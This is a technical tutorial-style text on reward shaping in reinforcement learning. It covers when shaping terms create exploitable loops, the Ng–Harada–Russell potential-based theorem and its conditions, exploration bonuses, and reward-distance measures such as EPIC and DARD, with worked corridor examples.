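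Some shaping rewards penalize retreat but leave out γ. *VLD* (2025), for instance, rewards a navigating agent with the previous distance to the goal minus the current one. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such differences cancel exactly only without discounting. With discounting, an agent that steps forward and then back gains reward overall, because the penalty comes one move after the reward and counts for less. If the corridor term gives b for a step right and −b for a step left, the agent gains 0.1b on each lap from cell 0. Pacing forever returns b/1.9, or about 0.53b. That is less than the first bonus alone, so the agent can't exploit the term by pacing.

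### The worst loop in the corridor

With the one-sided bonus, whether looping earns a higher return than finishing depends on the size of b. The following returns are for an agent that starts in cell 0, with γ = 0.9.

| Behaviour | Shaped return | Beats finishing when b exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.729 + 3.439b | – |
| Pace between cells 0 and 1 | 5.263b | 0.400 |
| Walk to cell 2, then pace between 2 and 1 | 5.737b | 0.317 |
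| Walk to cell 3, then pace between 3 and 2 | 6.163b | 0.268 |

In the last row, the agent collects b on moves one, two and three, which is worth 2.71b. It steps back on move four, then collects b on every second move from the fifth onwards, which adds 0.9⁴b/(1 − 0.9²) = 3.453b. The total is 6.163b, and setting it equal to 0.729 + 3.439b gives b ≈ 0.268.

Pacing at the start is the obvious exploit to check, and a designer who checked only that one would accept any bonus up to 0.40. But an agent in cell 0 gives up four bonuses as well as the goal if it doesn't walk on. By cell 3, it has already collected three of those bonuses and gives up only the last one and the goal. Loops close to success therefore deserve at least as much attention as loops at the start. (All three thresholds fall as the discount factor rises.)

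### Searching for exploits

If the environment has few enough states to list, a program can search for exploits exhaustively. The designer represents each state as a point and each move as an arrow labelled with its full shaped reward, including any step penalty. The designer then deletes every arrow that completes the task but keeps those that end the episode in failure.

A designer can search for positive cycles, which are loops whose rewards add up to more than zero, by reversing the sign of every reward and running the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm. Without discounting or a time limit, any positive cycle means the term fails, because an agent can always add another lap. With discounting, a cycle of L steps whose rewards total C per lap, discounted to the start of the lap, is worth C/(1 − γᴸ) if repeated forever, and the designer has to compare this with the return from finishing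 the task. The search also detects a reward for waiting, since waiting is a one-step loop, but it can't detect an incentive to quit.

Solving the environment with task completion forbidden catches all three faults. The program gives every state a value of 0, then repeatedly updates each value to the highest sum of shaped reward and γ times the next state's value that any allowed action gives. The values converge to the highest shaped return an agent can get from each state without completing the task. At γ = 0.9, a hundred rounds of updates shrink the initial error by a factor of almost 40,000.

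For the corridor with b = 0.3, this gives 1.85, 1.72, 1.58 and 1.42 for cells 0 to 3. Finishing from the same cells returns 1.76, 1.62, 1.47 and 1.30, so the term fails the test from every cell. With b = 0.25, finishing is better from every cell, but only narrowly. From cell 0, finishing returns 1.59, compared with 1.54 for not finishing.

Sometimes the cycle formula is enough to answer the question without a search. Hao's robot arm gets a one-sided bonus of 1 for each metre it moves closer to its goal. Hao deliberately does not subtract from this bonus when the arm retreats, so that it is free to detour round the pillars. The arm moves at most 0.05 metres per step, so a loop of L steps earns at most 0.025L. The step penalty takes away 0.05L, so every loop loses reward even without the distance penalty. The step penalty makes the bonus safe here, so a designer who later removed that penalty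 would have to repeat the check.

In a large environment, the designer can script the likely exploits. They can record a successful run, stop it at several points, including a few just before the goal, and make the agent step back and forth at each one. If one lap takes L steps and gains a discounted reward of C, then C/(1 − γᴸ) estimates the value of looping there. The designer compares this with the discounted reward that the recorded run earned from that point on. Two more scripts, one that stands still and one that fails as quickly as possible, test for waiting and quitting. Even if every script earns less than finishing the task, the reward may still have an exploit that the designer didn't script.

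### One-time milestones and best-so-far progress

The simplest fix is to give each bonus only once per episode. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) gives an agent early rewards when it comes within 200 metres of its goal, but only once at each location and only while the distance is falling. This is meant to stop the agent from repeatedly collecting rewards around the goal. According to the paper, a longer path can still yield slightly more reward than a shorter one.

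Rewarding each location only once makes the total finite, but the total can still exceed the goal reward. Under that paper's formula, a location 150 metres from the goal gives half the goal reward and one at 120 metres gives 80 percent of it, so together they give 1.3 times the goal reward. This does no harm if the agent can collect both and still finish. If collecting them uses up the time, or leads the agent somewhere it can't finish from, the completion inequality can fail.

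A best-so-far bonus applies the same idea to distance. The agent earns reward only when it gets closer to the goal than at any earlier point in the episode. *DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire et al., 2023) uses this for a simulated robot hand. The bonus is max(d_closest − d, 0) times a weight, where d is the current distance and d_closest is the smallest distance so far. The total can't exceed the weight times the starting distance, and the agent earns nothing by going back and forth or hovering near the target.

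The reward now depends on the record as well as the position, so the record has to be part of the state. Petrenko and colleagues include it in the agent's observations. The term should also reward only the improvement on the record. *PoliFormer* (2024) describes its reward as the change in distance since the previous step, given only when the agent sets a new record. Read literally, this means an agent could retreat a little, advance slightly past its record and be rewarded again for ground it had already covered.

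Each term still needs its own check. Petrenko and colleagues' reward for lifting an object has no such cap. Until the object is 15 centimetres above the table, the agent gets reward on every step in proportion to the object's height. In principle, it could hold the object at 14 centimetres and keep collecting reward. Whether that would earn more than finishing the task depends on the weights and the time allowed, and the paper doesn't report it happening. The researchers anticipated another exploit. If they rewarded lifting and moving towards the target at the same time, the agent might slide the object to the edge of the table and then stop trying to pick it up, to avoid dropping it. They therefore reward movement towards the target only after the lift.

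### Charging for lost progress

Best-so-far rewards let the agent keep what it has earned if it later loses its progress, while a potential-based term subtracts that reward. The usual objection to subtracting it is that some tasks require a retreat. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) observes that an agent may need to move away from the goal before it can reach it, and *PoliFormer* omits the penalty for moving away to encourage exploration. With a potential-based term, the agent recovers the penalty when it comes back, so a necessary detour doesn't reduce the total shaping reward over the episode. However, the agent receives the penalty first, which can discourage it early in training from taking a detour it has never completed.

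In block stacking, one clumsy move can topple a stack that took many moves to build. Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2019), in *Good Robot!*, first rewarded the robot for each successful grasp or placement. In one case, the robot repeatedly picked up an object and put it down in the same spot. It succeeded in 99 percent of its grasps but completed no trials.

Their replacement, the SPOT rewards, gives zero rather than a penalty for an action that reduces progress. Other successful actions earn their usual reward, which one version multiplies by the fraction of the task completed. Suppose the robot has stacked three blocks out of four. In that version, taking the top block off earns 0 and putting it back earns 0.75. The two moves return the stack to where it was with a net reward of 0.75, so the reward on its own fails the cycle test.

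The training procedure prevents this loop by resetting the scene when progress falls, so the robot never gets to put the block back. Another version of the reward also stops later rewards from counting towards an action that earned zero. Completed trials rose from 13 to 94 percent when the researchers introduced this zero-reward rule and the reset together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Anyone who reuses the reward without the reset loses the reset's protection against the loop.

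### Subtracting the bonus on success

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) trains agents to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key" in a grid world. Each simpler instruction an agent completes, such as going to the red ball, earns a bonus λ once per episode. If the agent completes the full task, *ELLA* subtracts these bonuses from the final reward, scaling each one up to undo the discounting since the agent earned it. A successful episode therefore has the same return as under the task reward alone, but an agent that fails keeps its bonuses.

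Unsuccessful episodes keep their bonuses. Cancelling those as well would preserve the best policy, but a failed attempt would then return zero and the agent would have less encouragement to try subtasks. The bonuses must therefore be small enough that failing with all of them is worse than succeeding:

λ < γᴴ r_H/|G|,

where H is the maximum number of steps, r_H is the reward for succeeding on the last of them and |G| is the number of different subtasks. A failing agent can collect at most |G|λ, and even the slowest success is worth γᴴ r_H.

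This bound can be very tight. It is about 0.015 for one of the tasks, which has 128 steps, 36 subtasks, a discount factor of 0.99, and a reward of 2 out of a possible 20 for succeeding at the last moment. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that a designer who knows how quickly a good policy finishes, or how many subtasks are actually available, can relax the bound.

Suppose the agent in the corridor receives λ the first time it reaches each of cells 1, 2 and 3, and a penalty at the goal cancels these bonuses in the discounted return. The best policy takes four moves, so the same reasoning gives λ < 0.729/3 = 0.243. The exact limit is 0.729/2.71, or about 0.269. With λ = 0.3, an agent in cell 3 would take a penalty of 1.12 to collect a goal reward of 1, so it should stop one step short.

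The guarantee covers only states from which the agent can still solve the task. Once success is impossible, there is no later offset, so the best policy is to collect the remaining subtask bonuses.

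## Does the shaped reward have the same best policy as the task reward?

A shaping term can pass the completion test and still lead the agent to reach the goal by a worse route. Suppose an agent has two routes to a goal worth 1, one of four moves and one of six, and γ = 0.9. Under the task reward, the short route returns 0.729 and the long one 0.590. A designer then adds a one-time bonus of 0.3 for passing a checkpoint on the third move of the long route. An agent that takes the bonus and never finishes gets only 0.243, so finishing is still better. But the long route now returns 0.833, so taking it is the best policy under the shaped reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same problem with one-time milestone bonuses in rewards written by language models.

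### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that if a shaping term has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the shaped reward and the task reward have the same optimal policies, whatever the environment and the task reward. They also proved that for any term without this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which the best policies under the shaped reward are not the best for the task. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a result similar to the first in 1975, and Ng and colleagues added the partial converse.

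The proof of sufficiency extends the cancellation that makes loops unprofitable. Over any sequence of N moves, only the two ends of the sum remain:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is bounded and is zero at terminal states, the first term on the right vanishes over a whole episode, so the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

Let Q(s, a) be the task return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The shaping term changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). It subtracts the same amount for every action available in s, so their ranking doesn't change. In cell 2 of the corridor, for example, the task return is 0.9 for stepping right and 0.729 for stepping left. The potential there is 0.5, and adding up the shaped rewards move by move gives 0.4 for right and 0.229 for left.

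Klassen points out that the same identity holds for every policy, including bad ones. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best shaped return therefore falls exactly 0.05 short of the best task return. This matters because trained agents are rarely exactly optimal.

### What necessity means

Under the second direction, other kinds of term may still be safe in a particular environment. Ng and colleagues write in their abstract that any other transformation may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. A designer who has one particular environment in mind has already made such assumptions. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* likewise observe that a larger class of terms may be safe once the transitions and the task reward are fixed.

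The bonus for stepping right in the five-cell corridor isn't potential-based, but with γ = 0.9 it leaves the best policy unchanged as long as b is below about 0.268. With γ = 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.021, so a bonus of 0.1 would change the best policy. A potential-based term would leave the best policy unchanged in both cases, provided that it used the learner's γ.

A shaping term without the potential-based form may still leave the best policy unchanged, but this isn't guaranteed, so the designer has to check it in the specific environment.

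### Checking the conditions

A shaping term can look potential-based in the code and still violate the proof's assumptions. The designer should check four conditions, each of which removes a specific leftover term from the sum.

| Condition | Leftover if it fails |
|---|---|
| The term uses the same γ as the learner | If the term uses g instead, an extra (g − γ)Φ(s′) on every move |
| The potential is bounded | γᴺΦ(s_N) may never shrink to zero |
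| Terminal states have zero potential | γᴺΦ(s_N) when the episode ends |
| The potential at a time limit matches the way the learner treats the limit | γᴺΦ(s_N), added or subtracted |

The first condition fails when a designer rewards the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which amounts to setting g = 1. The agent then gets an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on each move, which rewards it for being in high-potential states. Suppose the corridor potentials are doubled, to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the learner uses γ = 0.9. From cell 3, pacing between cells 3 and 2 forever collects 1.24 from this extra reward alone, while entering the goal gives 1, so the best policy under the shaped reward is to pace. With the original, smaller potentials, the same mistake would not have changed the best policy.

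An unbounded potential is a risk only when the number of states is unlimited or a learned potential can grow without limit. In an endless corridor with Φ(s) = γ^(−s), for example, each step right earns zero shaping reward. Ending the episode from cell 0 gives a shaping reward of −1, because the agent loses the potential of that cell. If the task reward for ending there is below 1, the agent gets a higher shaped return by walking right forever.

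### Terminal states

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows with a two-goal example why the potential of a terminal state matters. From a state with potential 0, the agent can enter goal g₁, which has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, or goal g₂, which has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Plainly, it should choose g₂. The shaped rewards are

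g₁: 0 + 1000γ
g₂: 100 + 10γ.

The shaped reward is larger for the wrong goal than for the right one whenever 990γ > 100, or γ > 10/99 (about 0.101). At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 for the wrong goal and 109 for the right one. If both goals have zero potential, the shaped rewards are 0 and 100, so the agent chooses the right goal.

Switching off the shaping reward on the final move while leaving the potentials alone doesn't fix the problem. Grześ had proposed this repair, but his 2017 paper explains that the same imbalance can occur one state earlier. If the potentials of 1000 and 10 belong to the states just before the two goals, the agent collects 1000γ on the way to g₁ and only 10γ + 100γ on the way to g₂. The shaping reward on the final move has to cancel what the agent has accumulated, which requires the goal's potential to be zero.

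Giving every terminal state the same nonzero potential isn't enough either, because the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) still depends on when the episode ends. A constant reward c on every step can therefore teach an agent to delay the end of an episode, although it is harmless in a task that never ends. The constant is equivalent to a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, which satisfies the theorem when there are no terminal states. A terminal state should have zero potential, so the mismatch penalizes finishing if c is positive.

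### Time limits

A time limit stops the agent in an ordinary state, whose potential is usually not zero. Grześ handles this by setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a fixed step limit. The same state keeps its usual potential in trajectories that pass through it.

The best policy can change if the potential of the last state is not set to zero. For example, if the corridor potentials are tripled to 0, 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 and the agent is in cell 3 with one move left, entering the goal gives 1 − 2.25 = −1.25. Stepping back to cell 2 gives 0.9 × 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.9, so stepping back is the better move under the shaped reward. If the potential of the last state is set to zero, stepping back gives −2.25 and entering the goal is better again.

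This solution suits tasks in which the time limit is part of the task and nothing after it counts. The agent should then be able to observe how much time is left, because the shaping reward for the same move depends on it. Many limits exist only to restart training, and a learner that handles them properly adds the estimated value of the state it had reached. That estimate is a shaped value, so it already contains −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term. The designer should therefore keep the ordinary potential at these limits. Setting it to zero would subtract the potential twice and penalize the agent for being close to success when time ran out.

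### Potentials that change during training

Designers often don't know a good potential in advance, and let a program improve it while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the term uses the potential that each state had when the agent arrived there:

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′. The sum over an episode is then −Φ(s₀, t₀), and the potential never has to settle down. They demonstrated this with potentials that stayed random throughout training. (When several agents learn together, the guarantee is weaker. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, meaning the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone, but it can change which of them the agents reach.)

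The timing is easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent enters cell 2 when its potential is 0.5, and an update then raises the potential to 0.8. On the next move, the program has to subtract the 0.5 that it added. Subtracting 0.8 would give the agent a net penalty of 0.3 for visiting cell 2, even though the update rated that cell more highly.

Many learning algorithms also store past moves in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If only the arrival state's potential is updated, the potentials no longer cancel. Recomputing both states' potentials with the current potential function gives a valid potential-based term at that moment, but the agent then trains on a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem doesn't guarantee stable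 learning. Bahrpeyma also cautions that if the potential depends on the learner's own internal estimates, the proof applies to an enlarged problem whose state includes those estimates, which doesn't by itself guarantee that the best policy in the original environment stays the same.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) applies most of the checklist to a learned potential. A small vision language model picks the image closer to the goal from each pair, and a second model learns a score from these choices. The program maps the score to the range 0 to 0.9, sets it to zero at terminal states and recomputes both potentials in the replay buffer after each update. The cap of 0.9 keeps the shaped reward for reaching the goal positive, since the goal itself is worth 1, but invariance doesn't require it. Errors in the comparisons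 can slow the agent's learning, but under the theorem they can't change which policy is best, so a small model is good enough.

### Terms that depend on the action

Advice often concerns actions, such as "brake here", so a designer may want a potential Φ(s, a) for each state-action pair. The sum of the shaping rewards then reduces to −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state. If two actions are worth 1 and 0.9 for the task, and the designer gives the better one a potential of 0.5 and the other 0, their shaped values are 0.5 and 0.9, so the recommended action looks worse. To correct for this, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action, a rule from Wiewiora and colleagues (2003).

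In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, claimed to have gone much further and made any reward safe. The designer supplies an arbitrary advice reward A(s, a). While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second value function Φ from the negated advice. Once learning has settled, the value function satisfies, on average,

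Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The potential-based term therefore ends up equal to the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that the agent had to add back only the initial potential Φ₀, so that starting from zero would make any correction unnecessary. In a 20 × 20 grid, they rewarded steps right and down, towards the goal. An agent that received this reward directly fell into a loop and got worse over time, while one that received the converted version learned faster than an agent without advice.

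*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identified the flaw. When the agent chooses an action at time t, the shaping rewards still to come add up to −Φₜ(s, a), which involves the current potential, not the initial one. Φ₀ is the right correction only for the very first state and action. A simpler reason to doubt the original claim is that if the term ends up equal to the advice, the agent is then training on the task reward plus the advice, which the method was supposed to avoid.

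The 2015 experiments used only good advice, so they couldn't reveal this. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2 × 2 grid with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal, and the agent failed to learn the best policy, even with more exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed that. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, because the potential it added back was more negative than the one it had used earlier to shape the reward.

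Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns one value function from the task reward and another from the advice, and chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice falls steadily to zero, after which the agent uses only the task value function. PIES learned the best policy with bad advice and learned faster with good advice. However, the researchers tuned how quickly the weight fell to suit the quality of the advice, using 5 episodes for the bad advice in the small grid and 50 for the good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't do this, and *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes the fixed schedule for that reason.

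### Exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses, also called intrinsic motivation, reward an agent for encountering something unfamiliar. They are shaping terms, but most are not potential-based. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that two widely used bonuses, E3B and NovelD, are not potential-based and warns that they may alter the best policy. A well-known failure is the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent stays in front of a source of random novelty and neglects the task.

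Such a bonus may not even favour exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) studies an agent that can either make an informative inspection or keep a random display switched on. The bonus for an observation is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen it. Over any horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes the bonus skips the inspection, because the display keeps producing a wider variety of observations. Rewards for surprise have a similar fault, because the agent can collect them from the display's known randomness without learning anything.

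One response is to build the bonus as a difference of potentials from the start. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) does this with distances in a learned representation of the states. Another is to convert an existing bonus. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* lets the agent collect its bonuses throughout an episode and subtracts them all on the last step. Because the last step is discounted most, the subtraction must be scaled up to cancel the earlier bonuses, and it becomes very large in long episodes. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, bonuses with a discounted total of 1 require a final penalty of about 23,000.

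*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the conversions on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent rarely scores without an exploration bonus. The method with one final penalty never scored. A version that subtracts each bonus one step later scored less than the unconverted bonus. PIES, which the researchers adapted to fade the bonus out by the middle of training, did well at first, then declined as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

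Forbes and colleagues argue that the potential-based form is stricter than necessary. It gives every action in a state the same total shaping reward, while optimality requires only that the best actions for the task stay tied and the others stay below them. Their method, ADOPS, uses separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus, and corrects the bonus only when it would break this ordering. Suppose the current state is worth 5 for the task and 2 in bonuses, 7 in total. An action worth 4.5 for the task and 3.5 in bonuses is worse for the task but has a higher total, 8, so ADOPS cuts its bonus by slightly more than 1 to bring the total below 7. If an action is worth 5.5 for the task and 1 in bonuses, it is better for the task but totals only 6.5, so ADOPS adds 0.5 to raise the total to 7.

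All three versions of ADOPS beat the earlier conversions. One of them, which phases the correction in gradually, also beat the plain bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). These results are promising, but they come from one game. The theoretical guarantee assumes accurate value estimates and an algorithm that does not settle on a policy if changing a single action would improve it. The estimates are poor early in training, which is why phasing in the correction helps.

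### Solving both versions

When the environment is small enough to solve, the designer can compare the best policies directly, without a theorem. The designer first lists every state, including whatever the shaping term depends on, such as which milestones the agent has passed. A program then solves the environment once with the task reward and once with the shaped reward. It uses the same repeated updates as the search for exploits, except that the agent is allowed to finish. For each state, the program compares the set of highest-value actions under the two rewards.

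The values are never quite exact, so the program should treat nearly equal actions as tied. If the largest change in the last round of updates was δ, each value is within γδ/(1 − γ) of the truth. The term passes if, in every state, each action that is best under the shaped reward is also best under the task reward. Policy invariance in the strict sense requires the sets to be identical, but a term that merely breaks ties costs nothing. (This holds with discounting. Without it, stepping left in the corridor is as good as stepping right, since the agent can always turn round later, and an agent that always steps left never arrives.)

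For the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the action values are as follows.

| Cell | Task reward: right, left | Bonus of 0.3: right, left | Potential-based: right, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729, 0.656 | 1.849, 1.664 | 0.729, 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.810, 0.656 | 1.721, 1.664 | 0.560, 0.406 |
| 2 | 0.900, 0.729 | 1.579, 1.549 | 0.400, 0.229 |
| 3 | 1.000, 0.810 | 1.300, 1.421 | 0.250, 0.060 |

The bonus changes the best action in only one of the four cells, but that cell is next to the goal, so the agent never finishes and loses the whole task return of 0.729. The share of states where the two policies differ is therefore a poor measure of harm. The designer should also compute the regret by running the best shaped policy under the task reward.

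The gaps between action values are also worth checking. The potential-based term leaves them unchanged. A bonus of 0.2 passes the test but narrows the gap between right and left in cell 3 from 0.19 to 0.048, so a smaller error in the agent's estimates is enough to turn it away from the goal.

### Every safe change in a known environment

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the 1999 theorem by characterizing all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. It also examines which changes preserve other things a reward function determines, such as its ranking of trajectories.

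For optimal policies in a known environment, the condition follows from the definition of an optimal value. A new reward R′ has the same optimal actions exactly when there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all others. This allows far more than potential-based terms. The designer can multiply the reward by a positive number, lower the reward for an action that was already bad, or change the reward for a move that can't happen. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, the designer can add 1 to the reward for one outcome and subtract 1 from the other.

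Most of these changes preserve the best policy only because of facts about the environment. If the two outcomes stop being equally likely, the last change adds a real incentive. Checking the condition also requires knowing which actions were optimal, so it is no easier than solving both versions.

Which reward changes are safe also depends on how the agent chooses actions. Skalse and colleagues also consider policies that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. Doubling the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but it makes such a policy less random. Adding a potential-based term changes neither policy, because it preserves the differences in value between actions.

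### How much a small term can cost

If the designer can't solve the environment but knows that the term is small, a bound limits the damage. Suppose the shaping reward never exceeds ε in size on any move. Over an episode, its discounted sum is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ) in size. Let π be the best policy for the task and π′ the best under the shaped reward, and write G for a policy's task return and G′ for its shaped return. Then

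G(π) ≤ G′(π) + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ G′(π′) + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ G(π′) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The middle step holds because π′ has the highest shaped return. The regret, G(π) − G(π′), is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

No bound smaller than 2ε/(1 − γ) holds for every environment. Suppose the agent chooses once between two endless jobs, one of which gives 2ε more reward per step than the other. A shaping term that subtracts ε per step from the better job's reward and adds ε to the worse one's makes the shaped rewards equal, so the agent may pick the worse job and lose 2ε/(1 − γ) in discounted task reward.

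Most terms do much less harm than the bound allows, because they don't work against the best policy on every step. For the corridor bonus of 0.3, the bound is 6, but the agent can lose at most 0.729. The bound also grows quickly with γ. To guarantee a regret below 0.01, the term must be below 0.0005 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.00005 at γ = 0.99, which is too small to help most learners.

A designer who can estimate the shaping term's discounted total for particular policies can get a tighter bound. By the same argument, the regret is at most the total for π′ minus the total for π. In the corridor, this bound is 1.849 − 1.032 = 0.817, close to the true regret.

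The bound is loosest for potential-based terms. The one in the corridor reaches 0.75 in size, which gives a bound of 15, but its regret is zero. Size alone doesn't show whether a large term is harmful. The designer can correct for this by first subtracting the potential-based term that brings the shaping term closest to zero, then applying the bound to what is left.

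## Estimating the match when the environment is too large to solve

A robot or a video game usually has too many states for a program to solve the task with and without the shaping term and compare the best policies. The designer can still run some policy, record a sample of moves, and calculate the task reward and the shaping term for each one. The sample can show how much of the term is potential-based, and therefore harmless, and how large the rest is, but it can't prove that the best policy is the same with and without the term.

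### Fitting a potential to the term

Let F be the shaping term. The designer looks for the potential Φ that minimizes

Σ [F(s, a, s′) − (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))]²

over the sampled moves, with Φ fixed at zero in terminal states. With a few thousand states, this is an ordinary linear regression with one unknown per state. In a larger environment, a neural network can calculate the potential from a description of the state. The fitted part of the term can't change the best policy, so only the leftover needs examining.

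In the corridor with γ = 1, the one-sided bonus gives b for a step right and 0 for a step left. A potential of bs/2 gives b/2 for a step right and −b/2 for a step left. Subtracting these from the bonus leaves b/2 in both cases, so between non-terminal cells the bonus equals a potential-based term plus b/2 for every move. The potential-based term cancels around a loop, so an agent that steps right and back has a net gain of b, all of it from collecting the extra b/2 twice.

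The fit can miss a reward given on every move. A free constant in the fit would absorb the b/2 and make the bonus look safe. Even without one, when γ is below 1, a constant reward c is equivalent to a constant potential until the episode ends. At γ = 0.9, only the move into a terminal state has a leftover, of −9c. The sample should therefore include finished episodes, and the fit should have no free constant.

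Successful runs alone make a poor sample. An agent that walks straight to the goal only steps right, and at γ = 0.9 potentials of −3.439b, −2.71b, −1.9b and −b in cells 0 to 3 reproduce its bonuses exactly, so the leftover is zero. The fitted potential gives a penalty of 0.71b for stepping back from cell 3, where the actual term gives none, but the sample has no backward steps that would reveal the error. The same thing happens whenever the sampled trajectories never revisit a state or cross one another, as is common with continuous positions and speeds. A flexible enough potential can then fit any term, so the designer should measure the leftover on episodes that the fit didn't use.

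*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a way to test a term without fitting anything. It shows that a potential-based term gives the same discounted total along any two paths with the same start, end and length. From cell 1 of the corridor, stepping right and then left collects b, while stepping left and then right collects 0.9b, so the bonus can't be potential-based. If a simulator can return to a saved state, the designer can script such pairs of paths.

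A large leftover sometimes means only that the fit failed. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) fitted a neural-network potential to measure the difference between pairs of rewards. For one pair whose distance should have been 0, the fit gave 0.58.

### Removing differences that can't matter

Gleave and colleagues used the fit as a baseline for their own method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which needs no fitting. They designed it to compare a reward learned from data with the true one, but a designer can equally compare the shaped reward with the task reward. EPIC first converts each reward R to a standard form:

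C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for jumping from s to a random state. If a potential-based term raises Φ(s) by 1, every reward for leaving s falls by 1. The average also falls by 1, and the formula subtracts it, so the two changes cancel. The other averages cancel changes in Φ(s′) and any constant in the same way.

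EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a sample of moves, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 when one is a positive multiple of the other and 1 when they are exact opposites. Computing it requires a sample of moves and a reward function that returns a value for any state s, action a and next state s′, but no model of the environment and no training. On a simple task in which a point moves along a line, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while Gleave and colleagues estimated that training policies for the same rewards would take over four hours.

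EPIC comes with a bound on regret. If π_A and π_B are the best policies under rewards R_A and R_B, the return under R_A that an agent loses by following π_B is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ D/(1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the reward. K measures how well the sample covers the moves that the two policies make. If a policy makes some move with probability 0.5 at some time step and the move is only 0.001 of the sample, K is at least 500. If the sample can never contain that move, there is no bound.

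EPIC removes constants from rewards, which is a serious weakness for testing shaping terms, because Gleave and colleagues assume tasks that never end. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.2 on every move makes waiting better than finishing, but the EPIC distance between the rewards with and without it is 0. EPIC can detect the difference only if the sample represents the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever and receives no reward.

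### Keeping to moves that can happen

Most of the transitions EPIC averages over are impossible. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has 10,000 pairs of states, although an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. A designer may have no sensible way to set a progress bonus for a jump across the grid. A learned reward function will return a number for that jump, but nothing in its training makes the number meaningful.

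Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace the random jumps with moves from a model of the environment. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state the agent could reach from s in one move and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Potential-based terms still cancel, and the correlation step is the same as before. The last average can still include impossible moves, because it pairs a state reachable from s with one reachable from s′, but these are usually much less extreme than EPIC's.

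To test this, Wulfe and colleagues wrote a reward that was correct on every possible move and random on impossible ones. In a task where the agent dodges bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. They also compared two learned rewards for a simulated robot arm. Policies trained on the better one averaged a return of 82, and policies trained on the worse one averaged 33. On moves from a random policy, EPIC ranked the two rewards incorrectly, with a distance of 0.165 for the worse one and 0.182 for the better. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 differed only slightly despite the large difference in returns.

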